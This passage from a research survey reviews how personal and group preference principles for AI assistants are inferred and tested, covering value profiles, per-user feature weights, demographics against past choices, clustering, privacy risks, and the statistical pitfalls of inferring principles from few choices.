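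Training also shortened the summaries. On science explanations they averaged 53 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 536 before training and 3,175 for the raw choices. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because untrained summaries of about 79 tokens still won only 48%. The trained summaries were also more specific. For example, one for a user with the child persona described a preference for "child-centric language and simple definitions".

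A POPI summary is closer to a principle set than a SynthesizeMe persona is, because it describes what a model should produce. But it goes to the model that writes the answer, not to a judge, and nobody tests its sentences one at a time, so a user can't see which past choices support which part. Its main practical advantage is that it works with other models, so a user could in principle take a summary from one company's assistant to another's. When the researchers gave the science summaries to eight models not used in training, the average win rate was 71%, against 63% for raw choices. The role-play summaries averaged only 53%.

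However, the datasets favor the method because a user who is simply "a child" has one strong preference that explains most of their choices. The PRISM results suggest that real users have many weaker preferences. Chen and colleagues also assume that preferences stay fairly stable, so that one summary can be used for many later requests.

### One shared list with personal weights

A developer can use the same list of features for everyone and vary only the importance of each feature, rather than write a new description for each user. This needs less data, because the developer has to estimate only a few numbers per person.

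Movva and colleagues tested this with WIMHF on Community Alignment. They first fitted population-wide weights using only annotators who had made relatively few choices. For each of the more active annotators, they then adjusted the weights of selected features and left every other weight at the population average. The normal curve from the random-slopes model serves as a *prior*, a starting assumption that the person's choices can outweigh. Each adjusted weight starts at the population average, and the curve's spread determines how far a few choices can move it.

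A prior matters most when data are scarce. The population weight for paragraphs instead of lists is −0.37, with a spread of 0.42. Suppose a new user sees pairs of answers that differ only in this feature, by one standard deviation. The population weight implies a 41% chance that the user will pick the answer with more continuous prose. The table shows how the estimate changes as the user makes more choices.

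| The user's choices | Weight without a prior | Weight with the prior | Predicted chance of choosing paragraphs, with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | unknown | −0.37 | 41% |
| Paragraphs 3 times out of 3 | unlimited | −0.09 | 48% |
| Paragraphs 5 times out of 5 | unlimited | +0.06 | 51% |
| Paragraphs 13 times out of 16 | +1.47 | +0.30 | 57% |

Without a prior, if a user chooses paragraphs three times out of three, a larger weight always fits those choices better, so the estimate grows without limit and the model predicts that this user will always choose paragraphs. Three choices are too few to justify that prediction, because about 7% of average annotators would pick paragraphs three times in a row by chance. With the prior, the estimate moves most of the way to neutral but still slightly favours lists, and it favours paragraphs only after the fifth consecutive choice. The disadvantage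 is that someone with an unusually strong preference has to show it many times before the estimate fully reflects it.

Movva and colleagues estimated the adjustment from between 1 and 16 of each annotator's conversations and tested it on the rest. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random case where the annotator chose answer A above a random case where the annotator chose B (guessing gives 0.5). Personalising only the feature about paragraphs and lists raised AUC by up to 1.1%, with the largest gain at 16 conversations. With very few conversations, choosing those whose two answers differed most in format helped.

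The gain is small partly because only one weight is personal, and it can't affect predictions for the many pairs where its feature is absent. Movva and colleagues accept that methods without readable features may predict better, but their method lets developers choose what to personalise. A developer can give paragraphs to users who like them while keeping the weights on political content the same for everyone.

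Personal weights are also easy to correct, since a user could move a slider between "lists" and "paragraphs". But weights on a shared list of principles can't express a preference that the list doesn't include. Someone who wants every recipe to leave out coriander would need a principle of their own.

### Preference models that users can edit

Correcting a model is useful only if people's corrections make it more accurate. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested whether they do in two pre-registered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449.

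Their method also starts with a shared set of features, but language models supply them. A model reads pairs of options, gives reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films or "privacy" for dilemmas. For each dimension, the method then finds a matching direction in the numerical representation of the options, so that a change in wording can change the preference model.

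Each participant made 20 choices. In two of the three conditions, a panel after each choice listed three things the model had inferred from it. Someone who picked an action film might learn that the model now thought they loved intense action. Some participants could only accept or remove each inference, while others could change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The method averages these answers into a second estimate of the person's preferences, $\bar\theta$, and fits the final weights $\theta$ by minimising

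$$\text{error on the choices} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term acts like WIMHF's prior, except that it pulls the weights towards what the person has said about themselves instead of towards the population average. The number $\mu$ sets the strength of this pull.

Even without editing, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Editing added less. On dilemmas, accepting or removing inferences raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points, and using the scale raised it by 2.3. On films, the scale added 2.6 points, but accepting or removing inferences made no significant difference (−0.7). Editing helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, as is usual for a personal set.

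Participants liked the edited profiles better in every case, including the one where editing didn't improve accuracy. People may prefer a profile they have helped to write. For someone who cares about control, that is a benefit in itself, but it also means a developer can't take a user's approval as proof that the profile predicts that user's choices.

The experiments didn't involve choices between AI answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also extracted dimensions for AI answers, but 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, while ten captured about 15% for dilemmas and for films. Because answers vary in so many small ways, people may find it harder to correct a model's estimate of their taste in answers than its estimate of their taste in films.

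### Preferences applied in the wrong place

Even an accurate personal list can make answers worse, because a preference that holds in one setting may not hold in another. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that has stored the preference may recommend fast tracks. User B's principle about a "dark and ominous tone" carries the same risk if the next request is for a bedtime story.

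Feng and colleagues measured the problem with a test in which a model sees a request and a stored preference and has to decide how to use the preference. The right choice may be to ignore it, to use it alongside general suggestions, or to base the whole answer on it. When the preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the prompt had told them to judge whether the preference applied. With three to eight stored preferences, all irrelevant, people ignored every one in 75% of cases, and no model did so in more than 12%.

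Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, perhaps because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt. Their figures only partly support this, since the smallest model did worst with a single preference and best with several. The models they tested are also no longer the latest. The results still matter for every method in this section that puts a description of the user into a prompt, because those methods rely on the model to determine when the description applies.

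Feng and colleagues propose a remedy that makes the model reason about why the user phrased the request as they did:

$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{memory, request}) \propto P(\text{request} \mid \text{intent, memory}) \times P(\text{intent} \mid \text{memory})$$

For the sleep request, the last factor is high for rhythmic music, because this user usually wants it. But someone who wanted rhythmic music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the first factor is tiny and the model does not apply the preference. The remedy improved the models' judgement of intent by about 35% and fixed almost 80% of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant.

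A personal list could also include principles limited to certain topics, such as "in horror stories, prefer a dark tone". ICAI's two-user study prompted for rules of this kind. Each such principle applies to fewer requests, so a user needs more principles and more choices to support them. Personal weights on format also have this problem, though to a lesser degree, since someone who dislikes lists in an essay may want one for shopping.

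### Who else can read the list

Because a personal set is written in plain language, its owner can easily check it, but anyone else can understand it just as easily. A stranger who obtained one could read it in seconds, but would have to experiment to learn anything from a user's adjusted model weights. An employer, an insurer or an abusive partner might want to read a user's set, and a government could ask the developer to identify every user whose set mentions a particular belief.

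The privacy risk depends on what the user's file contains. SynthesizeMe's prompts include the user's past conversations, which may reveal more than the persona does. HyPerAlign needs examples of the user's writing, which could be private emails. A POPI summary is much shorter than the choices it summarizes and can leave out most of their details, but using it with another company's model means sending it to that company. *Value profiles* are sensitive by design because they describe a person's values in free text.

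Restricting the file to harmless-looking preferences reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Movva and colleagues found that the weights on environmental sustainability and on cultural or spiritual reflections, as opposed to practical details, vary with annotators' politics. Even the weight on paragraphs carries some demographic information. Someone could probably learn little about a user from one such weight, but could use a long list of them to guess facts the user never disclosed. The guess could also be wrong, and the user could still be treated as if it were right.

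As precautions, a developer could keep the list on the user's own device, store only the features the user has agreed to personalise, and let the user switch personalisation off for a conversation. If a user removes a sentence from the list but the developer keeps the choices it was inferred from, the next round of inference may put it back. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete those choices too, or keep a record of what the user has rejected, though that record would also contain information about the user's values.

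## Whether groups or individuals are the better unit

Storing a person's earlier choices creates privacy risks that a developer could mostly avoid by asking for a few facts, such as age, country and religion. The choices are worth storing only if they predict the person's later judgements better than those facts do. Prediction matters most for people who often disagree with the majority, since a pooled principle set already suits most of the others. If most people consider a chatbot's reply harmless, for example, a developer could try to predict who will object from the groups people belong to or from what each person has objected to before.

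Most studies that compare group and individual approaches predict ratings and don't infer principles, but their results are still relevant to principle sets. If knowing someone's group barely helps a model predict their judgements, principles inferred from that group are unlikely to describe that person well.

### How value profiles work

The most thorough comparison comes from Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They use one language model, the *encoder*, to turn some of a person's past ratings into a value profile, a bulleted list of values and beliefs that might explain those ratings. They prompt it for general beliefs and allow it to speculate. A second language model, the *decoder*, uses the profile to estimate the probability of each rating the person could give a new item. For example, if a profile mentions a high tolerance for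 offensive language, the decoder should raise the probability that this person will call a rude joke harmless.

Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder. This helps keep the profiles readable, because training both models together might have rewarded wording that only the decoder could use. They trained on half of the raters and tested on the other half, with five different random splits. For each test rater, the encoder wrote a profile from some of the ratings, and the decoder used it to predict the rest. Because the decoder had not been trained on these raters, its only information about them came from their profiles.

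For comparison, the researchers trained other decoders that received the rater's demographic details, up to 32 of the rater's past ratings in raw form, or no information about the rater.

### Measuring how much a description helps

If the decoder gives probability $p$ to the rating that a person actually gave, its loss on that rating is $-\ln p$, which is small when $p$ is high. The *usable information* in a description is the amount by which it lowers the average loss on held-out ratings:

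$$I(\text{description}) = \text{loss without it} - \text{loss with it}$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. On OpinionQA, a survey of political opinions in the US, the loss was 0.987 without any description and 0.870 with a profile, a gain of 0.117 nats. The geometric mean of the probability that the decoder assigned to the right answer rose from 37% to 42%. With up to 32 raw answers, the loss was 0.829, a gain of 0.158 nats, so the profile kept 74% of the usable information in the raw answers.

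| Dataset | What people judged | All demographics | Value profile | Raw ratings | Share the profile kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US political questions | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | Online comments | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | Moral questions | not available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
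| Habermas | UK political questions | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
| PRISM | AI answers | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

On the four large datasets (the first four rows), profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information. They also beat demographics on every dataset that included demographic data, except OpinionQA.

On hate speech and DICES, demographic details helped the decoder less than a single earlier rating did. On hate speech, one earlier rating gave the decoder 0.016 nats, about five times as much as 18 demographic details together. On DICES, one rating gave 0.025 nats and five demographic details gave almost nothing. On OpinionQA, however, the demographic details helped more than eight earlier answers did, but less than sixteen.

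The OpinionQA result depends mainly on politics. Political ideology alone gave 0.091 nats and party 0.069, while sex, race, education and income gave no more than 0.004 each. People who call themselves conservative have already stated a political opinion, so this demographic detail is much like one of their own earlier judgements. Combining a profile with demographics gave 0.158 nats, as much as the 32 raw answers.

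There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The DICES decoder learned from only about 80 people, which is probably too few to connect five demographic traits with ratings, so the table may understate how much demographics could help predict them. Profiles also need a capable encoder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles behind the results above, and when a smaller model wrote the DICES profiles, the predictions were worse than with no description at all. Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, which makes its judgements unusually easy to summarise. PRISM is the only one of these datasets about choices between AI answers, and it is so small that the margins of error are about as large as the differences.

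The decoder does at least respond to the profiles as a reader would expect. In a separate test, a language model received two profiles and two sets of predictions and had to match them. It matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, about choosing not to get a vaccine, one profile stressed individual liberty and the other the collective good. The correct match for the liberty profile was a 92% chance of judging the choice moral.

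### Predicting people the model has never met

A shortage of raters doesn't fully explain why demographics did so badly. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for that person, or both.

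When the same people appeared in the training and test data, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Each person's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. When the test data came from new people, predictions using demographics were hardly better than those using the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics mainly helped with annotators whose combination of traits was unique. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, a model can learn her habits under that description without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. A group principle set could have the same flaw if a few active members supply most of the group's choices. To detect it, researchers would have to test the set on members whose choices they hadn't used to infer it.

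*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used choices between AI answers, which are closer to the data behind principle sets. Its 32 trained annotators compared answers from HH-RLHF for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could also choose "neutral". A language model read between one and eight of an annotator's judgements, then predicted their judgements on 60 other pairs. In the best case, it was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the same model without examples. Adding the annotators' own explanations, recorded while they watched a replay of the task, helped most. Adding logs of how they had moved through the interface often made predictions worse.

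However, annotators who often disagreed with the consensus were harder to predict. Earlier judgements therefore predict less reliably for the people whom a pooled set of principles serves worst.

Which earlier judgements a model receives also matters. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) tested what helps predict Reddit users' verdicts on social norms. Demographic details were the most useful self-disclosures, but five of a user's own comments, chosen for their similarity to the case at hand, were more useful. Those five comments also worked better than many or all of that user's posts.

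Once a model has a good description of someone's values, demographics may add little. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), language models received accounts of individual people's values and retook the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, on their behalf. Removing demographic details lowered average accuracy across 12 countries from 90.78% to 90.54%. This test favours the accounts because they contained direct evidence about the answers.

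### Groups found through people's ratings

Groups don't have to be demographic. Sorensen and colleagues also looked for groups of raters whom a single value profile describes well. Their method compares each rater with a set of profiles rather than with other raters, so unlike agreement-based clustering, it doesn't need raters who judged the same items.

The method starts with 100 individual profiles drawn at random. The decoder predicts the ratings of every item under each profile, and the method then adds up each rater's loss under each profile. This invented example has four raters and three candidate profiles:

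| Rater | Loss under P1 | Loss under P2 | Loss under P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

P1 might describe someone who tolerates offensive language, P2 someone who is sensitive to it, and P3 someone in between. With one cluster, everybody gets P3, which has the best total (2.2) although it isn't the best profile for anyone.

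With two clusters, each rater gets whichever of the two chosen profiles fits better. P1 and P2 give 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6, compared with 1.8 for P2 and P3 and 2.0 for P1 and P3. The compromise disappears, and allowing a third cluster wouldn't bring it back, because all four raters would keep the same profiles.

This can make predictions worse for someone with moderate views. A fifth rater with a loss of 0.6 under P1, 0.6 under P2 and 0.5 under the shared profile wouldn't change the choice of P1 and P2, but either one would predict that person's ratings less well than the shared profile did.

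There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles from 100, so the method can't try them all. It starts with an initial set and replaces one profile at a time with whichever candidate lowers the total most, until no replacement lowers it further. Starting from P1 and P3, it would replace P1 with P2, which lowers the total to 1.8, and then P3 with P1, which lowers it to 1.6. New raters join the cluster whose profile best predicts the ratings they have already given.

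The next table shows how much of the usable information in raw ratings the clusters kept.

| Dataset | Two clusters | Four clusters | Eight clusters | A profile for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

Sorensen and colleagues report 51% for two clusters on OpinionQA in their main text, but 56%, the figure shown here, in their detailed results. With either figure, the first two rows are the best evidence for groups. Two short descriptions kept more than half of what the decoder could learn from raters' own answers, and eight did at least as well as individual profiles. On DICES, even four clusters did better than individual profiles. This may be because a profile written from one person's ratings contains some wrong guesses, whereas clustering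 keeps only profiles that predict many people's ratings well.

Clustering worked much less well for hate speech and moral judgements. Perhaps people's views on those subjects differ in too many ways to fit a few groups, or perhaps the method failed to find the right ones. Sorensen and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations.

On OpinionQA, one cluster consisted mostly of self-described liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives, so a question about politics would have identified many of their members. On DICES, one of the two clusters tolerated offensive language and cared about intent, while the other reacted strongly to open hostility. When the researchers allowed four clusters, each contained nearly the same mix of ages, genders, races, education levels and countries, so a developer couldn't have found these groups by asking for demographic details.

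With this kind of group, a developer still has to collect individual data, because placing a new person in a cluster requires some of that person's own ratings. But the developer needs fewer principle sets, and the shared sets would contain no single person's details.

The profile clusters also beat the best single demographic grouping on all three large datasets that had demographics. On OpinionQA, for example, four clusters gave 0.109 nats, against 0.091 for ideology. But a developer can use several demographic details at once, and all of those on OpinionQA together gave 0.128 nats, slightly more than eight clusters.

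### How groups can differ without predicting individuals

Some studies find clear demographic differences in judgements of harm. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people who used social media more or had seen more toxic content online tended to rate AI-related prompts as more harmful. Annotators who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ratings. These traits also interacted, so that, for example, the effect of gender could differ between liberals and conservatives.

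These findings are compatible with the poor results for demographics on DICES. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another group of equal size call a reply harmful. With enough raters, that difference would be statistically significant. But both groups contain many people on each side, so knowing someone's group improves predictions of their answer by only 0.005 nats. To reach the 0.091 nats that ideology gave on OpinionQA, about 71% of one group and 29% of the other would have to say yes.

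The ten-point difference could still matter to a developer who sets one safety rule for everybody, because the rule would frustrate one group more often than the other. The developer would need demographic data to discover this, but those data are much less useful for working out what a particular member of either group wants.

Group membership may be more informative when the content concerns the group itself. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which demographic effects seemed strongest in such cases, for instance when LGBTQ annotators judged homophobic content. Averaging results over all topics could hide this pattern.

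### Moral judgements

A single set of moral principles for a group would make most sense if its members shared a moral outlook. Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, tested for this among 57 students, activists and researchers. Each participant completed a questionnaire from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Scores had no statistically significant relationship with gender, age or role. When the team clustered participants by their scores, 41 fell into one cluster and 16 into another that gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The second cluster included 32% of the women and 20% of the men.

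The sample was small and nearly all the participants were young, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Moral outlook wasn't a reliable predictor either. Participants judged YouTube comments about six celebrities in public controversies, and the two moral groups gave the same average score for unacceptability, 2.03 on a four-point scale. Gender separated the overall scores better, with women averaging 2.07 and men 1.96.

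The moral groups did differ about particular celebrities. For example, the group that valued loyalty, authority and purity more highly classified 21% of the comments about J.K. Rowling as attacks on her, compared with 13% for the other group. A grouping that helps predict reactions to one controversy may not help with another.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, modelled each annotator separately. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators had labelled for the same five moral concerns. For each concern, annotators marked whether the tweet showed a virtue, a vice or neither. The baseline was BERT, an older and much smaller language model, trained to predict these labels without information about who gave them. The researchers then added a layer that adjusts its predictions for each annotator. The simple version learns three numbers per person, which make each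 of the three labels more or less likely. The full version gives each person separate weights on 256 features of the text, so it can learn which kinds of tweet that person reacts to.

The baseline scored 62.6 out of 100 on macro-F1, the simple version 66.8 and the full version 72.8. The full version improved on the baseline most for purity (16.6 points) and authority (14.0), and less for loyalty and care (about eight each) and fairness (five). The simple version, which used only three numbers per person, achieved about 40% of the total improvement, so part of what an individual model learns may be how readily someone uses a label rather than their moral views.

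The results also show why it is hard to sort people into moral types. Two annotators who had read similar tweets had similar tendencies on care but opposite ones on fairness. If they were grouped by their judgements about care, the group's predicted judgements on fairness would be wrong for one of them.

Ren and colleagues didn't have the annotators' demographic details, so they couldn't compare the two approaches directly. Their training and test data included the same 23 people. Their model can't predict a new person's judgements until it has learned from some of that person's labels, whereas a value profile can describe someone who wasn't in the decoder's training data.

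### The case for demographics

A developer launching an assistant in a new country may have no individual data on what people there think about the questions they will ask, but may know how the population divides by age, religion and education. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation, which estimates how a country's population would divide over a survey question without using anyone's answers.

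The method always uses age and gender, and a language model adds education, religion or ethnicity if it judges them relevant to the question. The method then forms every combination of these characteristics and estimates each combination's share of the population by multiplying public statistics. If 20% of a country's adults are over 65 and 30% have a degree, it estimates that 6% of adults are graduates over 65, which is too high if older people are less likely to have a degree. The language model removes implausible combinations.

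A language model then writes several perspectives for each remaining group, because people who share an age and a religion can still disagree. Another model estimates how someone with each perspective would answer. The method averages these estimates within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested the new method on 2,088 survey questions from 131 countries, using four language models to estimate the answers. They measured error with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when the estimated and real distributions match. The new method's error was 8% to 26% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that gives each broad community one distribution of answers. Removing the demographic information usually made the estimates worse, so this information helps when a model has no answers to learn from.

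An accurate national estimate can still be wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally sized groups in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that reverses these figures gets both groups wrong but correctly predicts that half the population will choose A. To check for this problem, Wu and colleagues used individual survey records to reconstruct the real answers of 79% of their groups. The average error for a group was 0.267 with several perspectives per group and 0.381 with only one.

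Allowing only one perspective also hurt performance on the main benchmark more than any other change tested. Demographics were therefore most useful when the method assumed that members of a group would disagree. Using a single principle set for each group assumes that they will agree. A developer could write several sets for each group, but would then need a member's own choices, or a direct answer from that member, to know which to use.

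Wu and colleagues state that their method estimates the opinions of populations, not individuals. They also warn that the perspectives come from a language model's assumptions about each group, which may be stereotypes. The method is better suited to showing a developer which disagreements to expect in a new country than to deciding how an assistant should treat someone who lives there.

### What data would settle the question for a new domain

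The value of demographics varies so much between political opinions and toxicity ratings that a developer can't assume either result will hold elsewhere. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing demographics, earlier judgements and inferred profiles on the same questions, with similar amounts of training data. They also want researchers to report the size of each group and check whether a profile predicts better than simple descriptors or a few earlier answers.

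For an assistant that advises parents about their children's health, a useful study might recruit a few hundred parents from each group of interest and ask each of them for about 50 choices between answers. Everybody should judge some of the same pairs, and the researchers should repeat a few pairs some weeks later. If parents contradict their own earlier choices 20% of the time, no method can be expected to predict those choices perfectly. Some pairs should be ones on which the groups are likely to agree, because a model that relies on stereotypes may predict a disagreement that doesn't exist.

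The researchers would then set aside some of the parents and some of each of those parents' choices. They could compare predictions made from no information, demographics, a written profile, a small number of clusters, and one, two, four, eight and sixteen earlier choices.

Evaluations should report results for dissenters separately. The safest way is to identify dissenters by their earlier choices and then score all of their later ones, because scoring only the later choices that went against the majority would reward a model that always predicted disagreement.

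Group sets would be a sensible starting point for new users if demographics predicted their choices as well as ten earlier choices would, as on OpinionQA. If one or two choices predicted better than demographics, as on DICES, the developer should ask new users to compare a few answers instead of filling in a demographic form. If a few clusters kept most of the usable information, the developer could infer one principle set for each cluster and let users switch between them. If clusters kept little of it, as with hate speech, the case for personal sets would be stronger, provided that users were willing to make enough choices.

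## Whether inferred principles are the ones people hold

A principle set can predict someone's choices well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. This doesn't matter when a developer is checking a dataset for harmful patterns because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a pattern whether or not it caused the annotators' choices. It matters much more when an assistant applies a person's inferred principles to a new subject, or when somebody presents the principles inferred for a group as what its members want.

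### Why a choice doesn't reveal its reason

Bell and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer2 in which a user types the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, more than twice as long, picks out the two unfamiliar words and asks for context. The annotator chose the longer answer.

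The annotator's written explanation was about tone. The short answer came across as "a little snarky", and asking for English seemed dismissive, while the longer answer asked its questions considerately. Without that explanation, most readers would guess that the annotator wanted more detail, and a language model inferring principles might well guess the same.

"Select the more detailed answer" and "select the less dismissive answer" give the same verdict here, so the choice supports both equally. Only a pair on which they disagree, such as a short, warm answer against a long, curt one, can show which principle the annotator follows. If two principles agree on a share $q$ of $N$ pairs, the number of useful pairs is

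$$N(1-q)$$

If two principles agree on 90% of 50 choices, they disagree on only five. Someone who goes by tone four times out of five would still choose the warmer answer in three or fewer of those five pairs about a quarter of the time. ICAI scores each principle on all 50 pairs and doesn't look for the ones where they disagree, so both principles would score well and might end up on the list.

WIMHF has the same difficulty, as Movva and colleagues found in the Community Alignment dataset. Emphasising environmental sustainability lowers an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues looked at the conversations and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to be eco-friendly. Another wanted help building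 a first website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Someone who saw only the principle "select the answer that doesn't mention sustainability" could conclude that the annotators don't care about the environment, even though 75% of them describe themselves as politically centre or left-leaning.

The principle "Stick to what the user asked" explains these choices at least as well, and it would predict the opposite choice if someone asked how to reduce their household's emissions. But relevance may not fully explain the choices. In a third published example, the user asks why remote work is growing, and the rejected answer reasonably mentions lower emissions from commuting. The strength of the preference also varies with annotators' politics and country, so values probably play some part.

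### What people's own explanations add

Movva and colleagues checked their method, WIMHF, against annotators' explanations. Some Community Alignment annotators had written why they chose an answer, and WIMHF doesn't use these comments. For 5,000 random pairs, a language model compared the comment with the four features active for that pair. At least one feature matched the comment in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. In one pair, the annotator wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the feature for itemised lists was active.

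This is the best evidence that inferred features are related to people's reasons, but the comparison ignored direction. If an annotator praised an answer for discussing AI, that counted as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The result therefore shows that WIMHF often identifies what a person's reason was about, but not that it gets the preference right. Active features are also, by definition, ways in which the answers differ, so an explanation is likely to mention one of them whatever effect the regression estimates for it. However, many explanations are short or vague, which would lower the match rate even if every feature were correct.

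People's explanations can also be wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty online participants compared AI answers, and four times for each participant, the researchers treated the rejected answer as the chosen one. Thirty-nine participants didn't report any of the switches. Some justified the answer they hadn't picked. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, apparently remembering something about it even though they hadn't objected. The participants were judging unfamiliar text with little at stake, and might have noticed a switch on a subject they cared about. Still, a method that relies on written reasons, as GCAI does, can infer principles that people made up after choosing.

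Stated values and inferred principles can also differ because they describe different things. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what PRISM participants said mattered to them with what they rewarded. Their stated priorities matched the overall pattern of attributes in their feedback, but on average had almost no relationship with text features designed as proxies for those attributes. Someone who values accuracy may choose whatever looks accurate to them, and no simple text feature captures that. Concrete requests matched the feedback more closely, as participants who asked for a certain length tended to weight length accordingly. An inferred principle about bullet points and a stated belief in clarity may therefore both be true of the same person, but neither can substitute for the other.

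A person may not have one settled principle. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models people who judge a decision rule by several priorities at once. For example, someone might want an assistant to be both brief and thorough, and be unable to say which of two answers is better. If they can only choose "A" or "B", their choice is recorded as a preference they didn't have. The paper's analysis suggests that letting people say they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn what they want. Flanigan and Si also favour asking people about their priorities directly.

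### How chance produces convincing principles

All these problems are worse with few choices. Suppose a user has made nine, and a useless principle applies to all of them. Its verdicts are no better than tossing a coin, so the probability that it matches at least eight is

$$\frac{9+1}{2^9} = \frac{10}{512} \approx 2\%$$

The algorithm tests many principles, however, so some useless ones are likely to match by chance. Among 100 independent, useless candidates, about two will match eight or more choices on average, and the probability that at least one does is $1-(1-0.0195)^{100}$, or about 86%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of choices, with a match of at least 80% required each time.

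| Choices | Matches needed | Chance for one useless principle | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 2.0% | 86% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 86% |
| 30 | 24 | 0.07% | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Real candidates aren't independent. Many are near-duplicates, which makes a chance match somewhere on the list less likely. But the language model also writes each candidate to explain one of the nine choices, so the candidate should already match that choice and needs to match only seven of the other eight by chance. This raises its probability of passing by chance from 2% to 3.5%.

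The Bonferroni correction, commonly used when testing many principles, multiplies each probability by the number of tests. Movva and colleagues use it when they check their feature descriptions. With 100 candidates, even nine out of nine would fail the usual 5% threshold after correction, because $100/512$ is nearly 20%. A perfect record would need at least eleven choices to pass.

A principle can also match many choices because nearly everyone would agree with it. When Findeis and colleagues inferred principle sets for two Chatbot Arena users, the judge matched eight of one user's nine choices without any principles. If the judge also matches eight when given a principle set, a developer learns almost nothing about how that user differs from others.

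### Held-out choices and shuffled labels

The usual protection against principles that fit by chance is to infer the set from some choices and test it on others. A principle that fit the first batch by chance should be right about half the time on the second. Clifford and colleagues saw such a drop when they applied ICAI's principles by majority vote, from 69.5% accuracy on the choices used to find the principles to 60.7% on unseen ones.

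Holding out choices doesn't help much if there are only nine. A developer who sets three aside has six left for inference, and a principle set that predicts no better than chance will still get all three test choices right one time in eight. If a set truly reproduces 65% of someone's choices, which is a realistic rate, the developer needs about 45 held-out choices for that rate to be two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports the same problem in PRISM. Participants differed in stable ways, but estimates for individuals with short histories were hard to reproduce, and on average personal information improved the ranking of answers only slightly.

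For groups, a developer also needs to know whether the group label matters. Like *Are we chasing ghosts?*, *GRASP* (2023) compares real groups of raters with random ones. *GRASP*, a framework for analysing disagreement between groups, creates the random groups by shuffling the raters' demographic profiles many times.

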